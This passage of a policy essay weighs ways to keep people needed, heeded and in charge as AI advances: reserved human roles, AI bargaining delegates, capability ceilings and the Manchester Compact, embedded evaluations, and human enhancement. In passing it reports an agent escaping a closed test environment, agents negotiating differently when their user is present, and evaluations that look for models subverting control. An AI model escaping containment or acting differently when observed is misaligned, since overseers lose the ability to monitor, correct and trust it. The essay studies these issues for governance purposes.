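| US directive on autonomous weapons, 2012, revised 2023 | Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force | Whether a person approves each strike |
| Joint position of the American and Chinese presidents, 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | How either country could check the other |

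These rules can't make the person reviewing a decision think about it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was meant to speed up payment. Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into categories that determined what help they got. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. When Uber told a Dutch court that staff had reviewed its software's decisions to dismiss drivers, the court found that the review was little more than symbolic.

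A low rate of disagreement could also mean that the machine was usually right. A better test is whether reviewers disagree more often when it is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time a fault produced some incorrect scores, and researchers later found that staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, which gave them independent grounds for doubt.

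Two cases suggest that time and independent grounds for judgment also matter when military personnel respond to computer warnings. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computer of an American Patriot battery in Kuwait identified an approaching object as a missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether it was one. They fired at what was actually a British jet, killing the two airmen aboard.

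Airports have a partial remedy for inattentive review. Software inserts pictures of guns and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, and supervisors count how many the screeners spot. A benefits agency could similarly slip known mistakes into the cases its reviewers see. This would test whether reviewers can catch errors, but not whether they would dare to overrule a machine their managers trusted.

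Roles reserved for people survive competition best where decisions are slow. Human judges are therefore much easier to keep than human commanders of air defences, and a national law can require them in every court.

Even a role that is easy to reserve for people can become a formality. Britain relaxed its version of the European rule on automated decisions in 2025, largely to make AI easier to use. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, later revealed that he had asked ChatGPT to write it. Only the council had the legal power to pass the ordinance, but Rosário's colleagues did not know that AI had drafted it.

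### Delegates that bargain and vote

Most people have no reserved role and would need some other way to be heard. One option is an AI delegate, an AI system that represents one person's interests in negotiation, markets or politics. Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* makes the fullest case for giving everyone a delegate. Krier leads frontier policy work at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

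The essay builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy. It seldom is, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them. Governments therefore impose general rules, such as a ban on trucks, that treat trivial and serious harms alike. Krier thinks AI could make bargaining so easy that many of these rules would be unnecessary.

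Suppose a mother has a child with asthma. Her AI delegate learns from her conversations and choices how much she minds diesel fumes. When a delivery truck plans its route, her delegate and her neighbours' delegates quote a fee for using the street. The truck's software compares the fee with the cost of a detour, and either pays automatically or reroutes the truck. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the delegates drop the fee. On questions money shouldn't decide, such as the character of a neighbourhood, the delegates vote, and each resident's vote counts equally. The delegates could also vote on laws continuously, or pass a resident's vote on a technical subject to an expert she trusts.

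Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, imagines AI agents as people's "faithful representatives" that find partners, negotiate and verify agreements for them. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents can now do much of this work, and that the main obstacle is that websites block them, often secretly. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops for users, and in a preliminary ruling the court leaned towards requiring the website's permission as well as the user's. Under such a rule, a shop could bar an agent that was negotiating with it for a customer. Pattison and colleagues want the law to presume that people may do through an agent whatever they may do themselves, provided the agent identifies itself and whom it represents.

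#### Whom the delegate answers to

Krier compares a delegate's loyalties to Russian dolls. The law is the outermost doll, so no delegate may help with a crime. The rules of the company that provides the delegate come next, and the delegate serves its user within both limits. Krier relies on competition to keep these companies honest, because users can leave a provider whose delegates serve them badly.

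Being able to switch AI delegates protects users only if they can tell when a delegate is serving them badly. Someone who overpays for a phone contract can find out by comparing prices with a friend, but a woman whose delegate cast 400 votes on planning questions last year can't easily find out whether it traded away something she cared about. Watching it work for a day may not help, because *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that a user's presence changes how agents negotiate. A delegate that has spent ten years learning her tastes is also hard to replace unless she can take what it has learned to another company.

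Closer supervision also has a drawback. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a randomised study of group bargaining, found that people who received AI advice or coaching often changed or ignored the suggestions to make their offers more cautious and socially acceptable, which reduced the gains from trade. The study suggests letting the agent act but giving its user a short period to veto each deal. Someone with hundreds of small deals a day wouldn't notice most of those periods. People may also have good reasons for their caution, such as wanting to avoid seeming greedy.

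#### Unequal delegates

Krier expects delegates to become cheap enough for everyone, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But agents in a negotiation compete with each other, unlike phones, so it matters which side has the better one. In simulated sales for *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), weak selling agents made substantially larger concessions to strong buying agents. The losses on each sale were small but would add up over many sales. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. Results varied more than when people bargained directly, so skill at instructing an agent may become an advantage. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that such patterns will be much harder to change once established.

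For people who can't afford a good agent, Krier proposes vouchers, like those Swedish parents use to choose a school, or a basic allowance of computing for everyone. Either could narrow the gap between agents but not the gap in wealth. Suppose the truck can take either of two streets, each with 50 households. Each household on the richer street would pay $2 to keep it away. Each household on the poorer street would pay 20 cents, although the children there have worse asthma. However good the agents are, the truck takes the poorer street, because the bids there total $10, compared with $100 on the richer street.

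The outcome also depends on what rights each side has at the start. If residents have a right to clean air, the company must pay the poorer street for the fumes. If the company has a right to drive there, residents get the fumes and no money. Krier acknowledges this, calls the starting position a constitutional choice, and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. Unequal delegates would therefore tend to reproduce unequal power in markets, but they need not do so in voting, as long as each person has one vote and a competent agent to cast it.

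One owner could also block a deal by demanding an absurd price. Krier would have homeowners privately state the least they would accept from a developer, and then pay them all one common price. He says exaggerating would gain them nothing, but that isn't quite right if every owner has to agree. Suppose nine owners would accept $20,000, a tenth wants $30,000, and the developer could pay $50,000 each. The tenth owner's demand sets the price, so asking for $45,000 would bring that owner $15,000 more if the developer accepts. Krier also proposes regularly taxing owners on whatever price they claim, which would deter exaggeration better.

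Delegates may also face prejudice. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports that players in three-player bargaining games offered less to opponents labelled AI, even when the label described a delegate acting for a person. In the delegate version, proposers labelled human offered an average of 3.17 points to opponents labelled human and 2.49 to those labelled AI. If this prejudice lasts, the openness that Pattison and colleagues ask of delegates would disadvantage the people who use them.

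Delegates would do well under competition because they save their users time and money and can spread without a treaty. But they can't defend anyone. Krier leaves it to the state to deal with violence and pandemics and to enforce contracts, and admits that no contract binds a ruler who can break it. Delegates could help people influence a government that already has to listen to them, but would help much less if the government could safely ignore them.

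### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Neither delegates nor reserved roles would stop AI from becoming too advanced for people to oversee. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, proposes to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

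Under the plan, AI companies would agree on a shared ceiling, which could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company that reached a threshold would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going further. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI wants a shared rule so that careful companies don't fall behind. It reports that it lost ground to competitors in September, when it suspended work on its strongest models because an agent had escaped from a closed test environment.

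OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if each word were one of four equally likely options. Lower scores are better. An inspector could measure perplexity on unpublished text with little effort, which would help enforcement.

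Perplexity is a poor way to compare AI with people, though. Researchers found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than small language models that could do hardly any useful work. The score also doesn't measure abilities that come from later training, better tools or running a thousand copies at once. A company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still build far more capable agents.

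Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also don't specify which people the comparison involves. If human ability includes what people can do with AI, every better model makes people more capable and helps to justify the next one. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, which would require companies to prove that a step is safe rather than critics to prove that it isn't. But until someone sets a numerical limit and a penalty, a company could accept both principles without changing its plans.

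Others have proposed stricter or more specific limits. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, wants to stop anyone from building AGI, partly through legal caps on computing. Inspectors can count chips, but better algorithms weaken any fixed cap. If efficiency triples each year, the same amount of computing achieves what would have taken 243 times as much five years earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for a slower rate of improvement rather than a fixed ceiling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and setting a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move computing and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI to more users.

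#### What a limit would cost

A limit could delay new medicines as well as dangers. Amodei, who wants to slow down, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million deaths. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.07 percentage points. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, or that a year would not reduce it, should oppose the delay.

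A ceiling means giving up less than this if AI below it can do most of the useful work. The ceiling would do the most harm to a country that obeyed it while a rival secretly continued past it, so the proposal depends heavily on inspection.

#### The Manchester Compact

Governments could supply some of the enforcement that OpenAI leaves out. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

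- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

Burnham acted after a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently behaves as its developers intend. If the institute is right, no company could honestly certify today that it meets the first guardrail.

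The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover nearly all the leading developers. But the group works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding. The four guardrails don't include a limit on capability or any penalties. Britain's most useful contribution may be technical, since the institute plans to publish draft international standards and has offered to evaluate companies' models.

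#### Seeing inside the companies

Outside experts have started to do some of this checking. In September leading AI companies promised evaluators the kind of access to training, testing and internal use that employees have, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who run them, announced in November that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert efforts to align or control them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly describe the limits on its work, but Apollo is there by invitation and can't insist on more access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI narrowed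 the pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo won't be able to reach a definite finding.

Apollo also wants companies to report how far they have automated their own AI development. People lose control of that development sooner if machines do it, and outsiders can't see the automation happening. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, notes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

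Anthropic says that Claude writes over 90% of its code. OpenAI valued its agents' research work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. But in a test by the research group Epoch AI, AI agents trying to invent a new training method achieved at most 15% of the improvement that human researchers had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). These figures are hard to compare, and all of them could be true, because writing code, leading a project and having an original idea are different things.

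Regulators would therefore need standard measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a set that includes the number of human researchers, how computing is divided between people and AI, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI subverts its instructions. Companies could report some of these confidentially, and governments could publish totals for the whole industry. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) uses the American government's database of the tasks in each occupation as a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) would add the share of standard research-engineering tasks that agents complete.

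Reporting costs very little, and a government can require it of every company in its territory. Reporting doesn't restrain anyone, but governments need it before they can enforce a rule such as IFP's, and it would let them notice a sudden rise in automation while people still understand the work.

### Making people more capable

OpenAI would let its ceiling rise as human abilities grow, so anyone who wants more advanced AI has a reason to want more capable people. Dean Ball expresses a similar hope with the term "man expanded", as does Narayanan with "co-superintelligence". People could improve by working with AI, connecting their brains to computers or changing their biology.

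Working with AI already helps many people, but a person and an AI together don't always do better than the AI alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Adding AI helped when people were better than it, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse.

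AI may do more to help people judge competing claims. In another 2024 experiment, people answered questions about stories they hadn't read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, using quotations that software checked against the text. Judges who followed these debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. It is still uncertain whether this works for a dispute about a new drug or a weapons treaty, which nobody can settle by checking a quotation.

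Brain implants have so far restored lost abilities rather than created new ones. In a 2023 study, a woman who could no longer speak clearly because of a nerve disease produced 62 words a minute through electrodes in her brain, about a quarter of them wrong. A man in a 2024 study reached about 97% accuracy at roughly half that speed. People ordinarily speak at about 150 words a minute. Faster connections may not help much, because the limit may be in the brain itself. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech estimated in 2024 that human thought and action proceed at only about 10 bits a second, far more slowly than the senses take in information.

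Biological enhancement is slower still. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can choose among embryos by their genes. Choosing the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence out of ten gives an average gain of about 1.54 times the standard deviation of the predictions among siblings. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom assumed in 2014 that this standard deviation could reach 7.5 IQ points, which gives a gain of 11.5 points. A 2019 study using the genetic predictors then available put the gain at about 2.5 points. Better predictors would raise this, but a child born in 2028 won't start work until about 2050. Drugs act at once, but trials of stimulants in healthy adults have found only small improvements.

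Machines improve much faster than any of this, so the human share of the work would soon become negligible. Suppose a person and an AI each do half of a job, and the AI's output then quadruples every year. After five years, the person does about 0.1% of the work. An enhancement that doubled the person's output would raise that share to about 0.2%.

This is a strong objection to the idea that enhancement will keep people needed. It matters less for keeping them in charge, because a person can direct work without doing much of it. But directing work requires understanding the options, and the gap in understanding between people and AI would widen too. Enhancement seems most useful when combined with a limit on AI capability, since even slow human improvement can narrow the gap while AI is held at that limit.

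Enhancement has a clear advantage over limits because it makes those who adopt it more competitive, so it needs no inspections or treaties. That competitive edge could also make enhancement hard to refuse. If employers or armies came to prefer people with implants, those who objected on religious grounds or couldn't afford them would lose influence to those who accepted. A policy meant to preserve human relevance could therefore reduce the variety of lives people can choose.

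### Needed, heeded or in charge

These proposals protect different parts of human relevance.

| | Needed | Heeded | In charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved roles | Yes, by law | Only if officials listen to the public | Over the reserved decision, if the official really makes it |
| AI delegates | No, since the delegate does the work | Yes, by wealth in markets and equally in votes | Only as far as the state lets votes decide |
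| Limits on AI | For longer, in work that AI below the ceiling can't do | Not directly | Yes, while people can monitor and stop the AI |
| More capable people | While they still add something | Not directly | They judge better but gain no new authority |

Reserved roles are the only direct way to keep people needed after machines can do their work. But they cover only a small number of people, who are needed only because the law requires them. A legislature can repeal that law, so these workers have much less leverage than miners had when nobody else could dig the coal. Income and ownership schemes would reach far more people and make them comfortable, but would not make them needed.

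Delegates would mainly help people get their views taken into account. A shift worker who has never had time to attend a planning meeting could have her views represented at every one, but she would be no better able to overrule a government that ignored the result.

Limits on AI capability do the most to keep people in charge, because an official can't usefully overrule a machine whose plans no one can understand. They also require more cooperation than the other proposals, and so far they have received the least. They would leave a great deal of power with whoever set them. If a few companies and two governments decided how capable AI could become, people would be in charge of the machines, but most people would have no more say in that decision than they have now.
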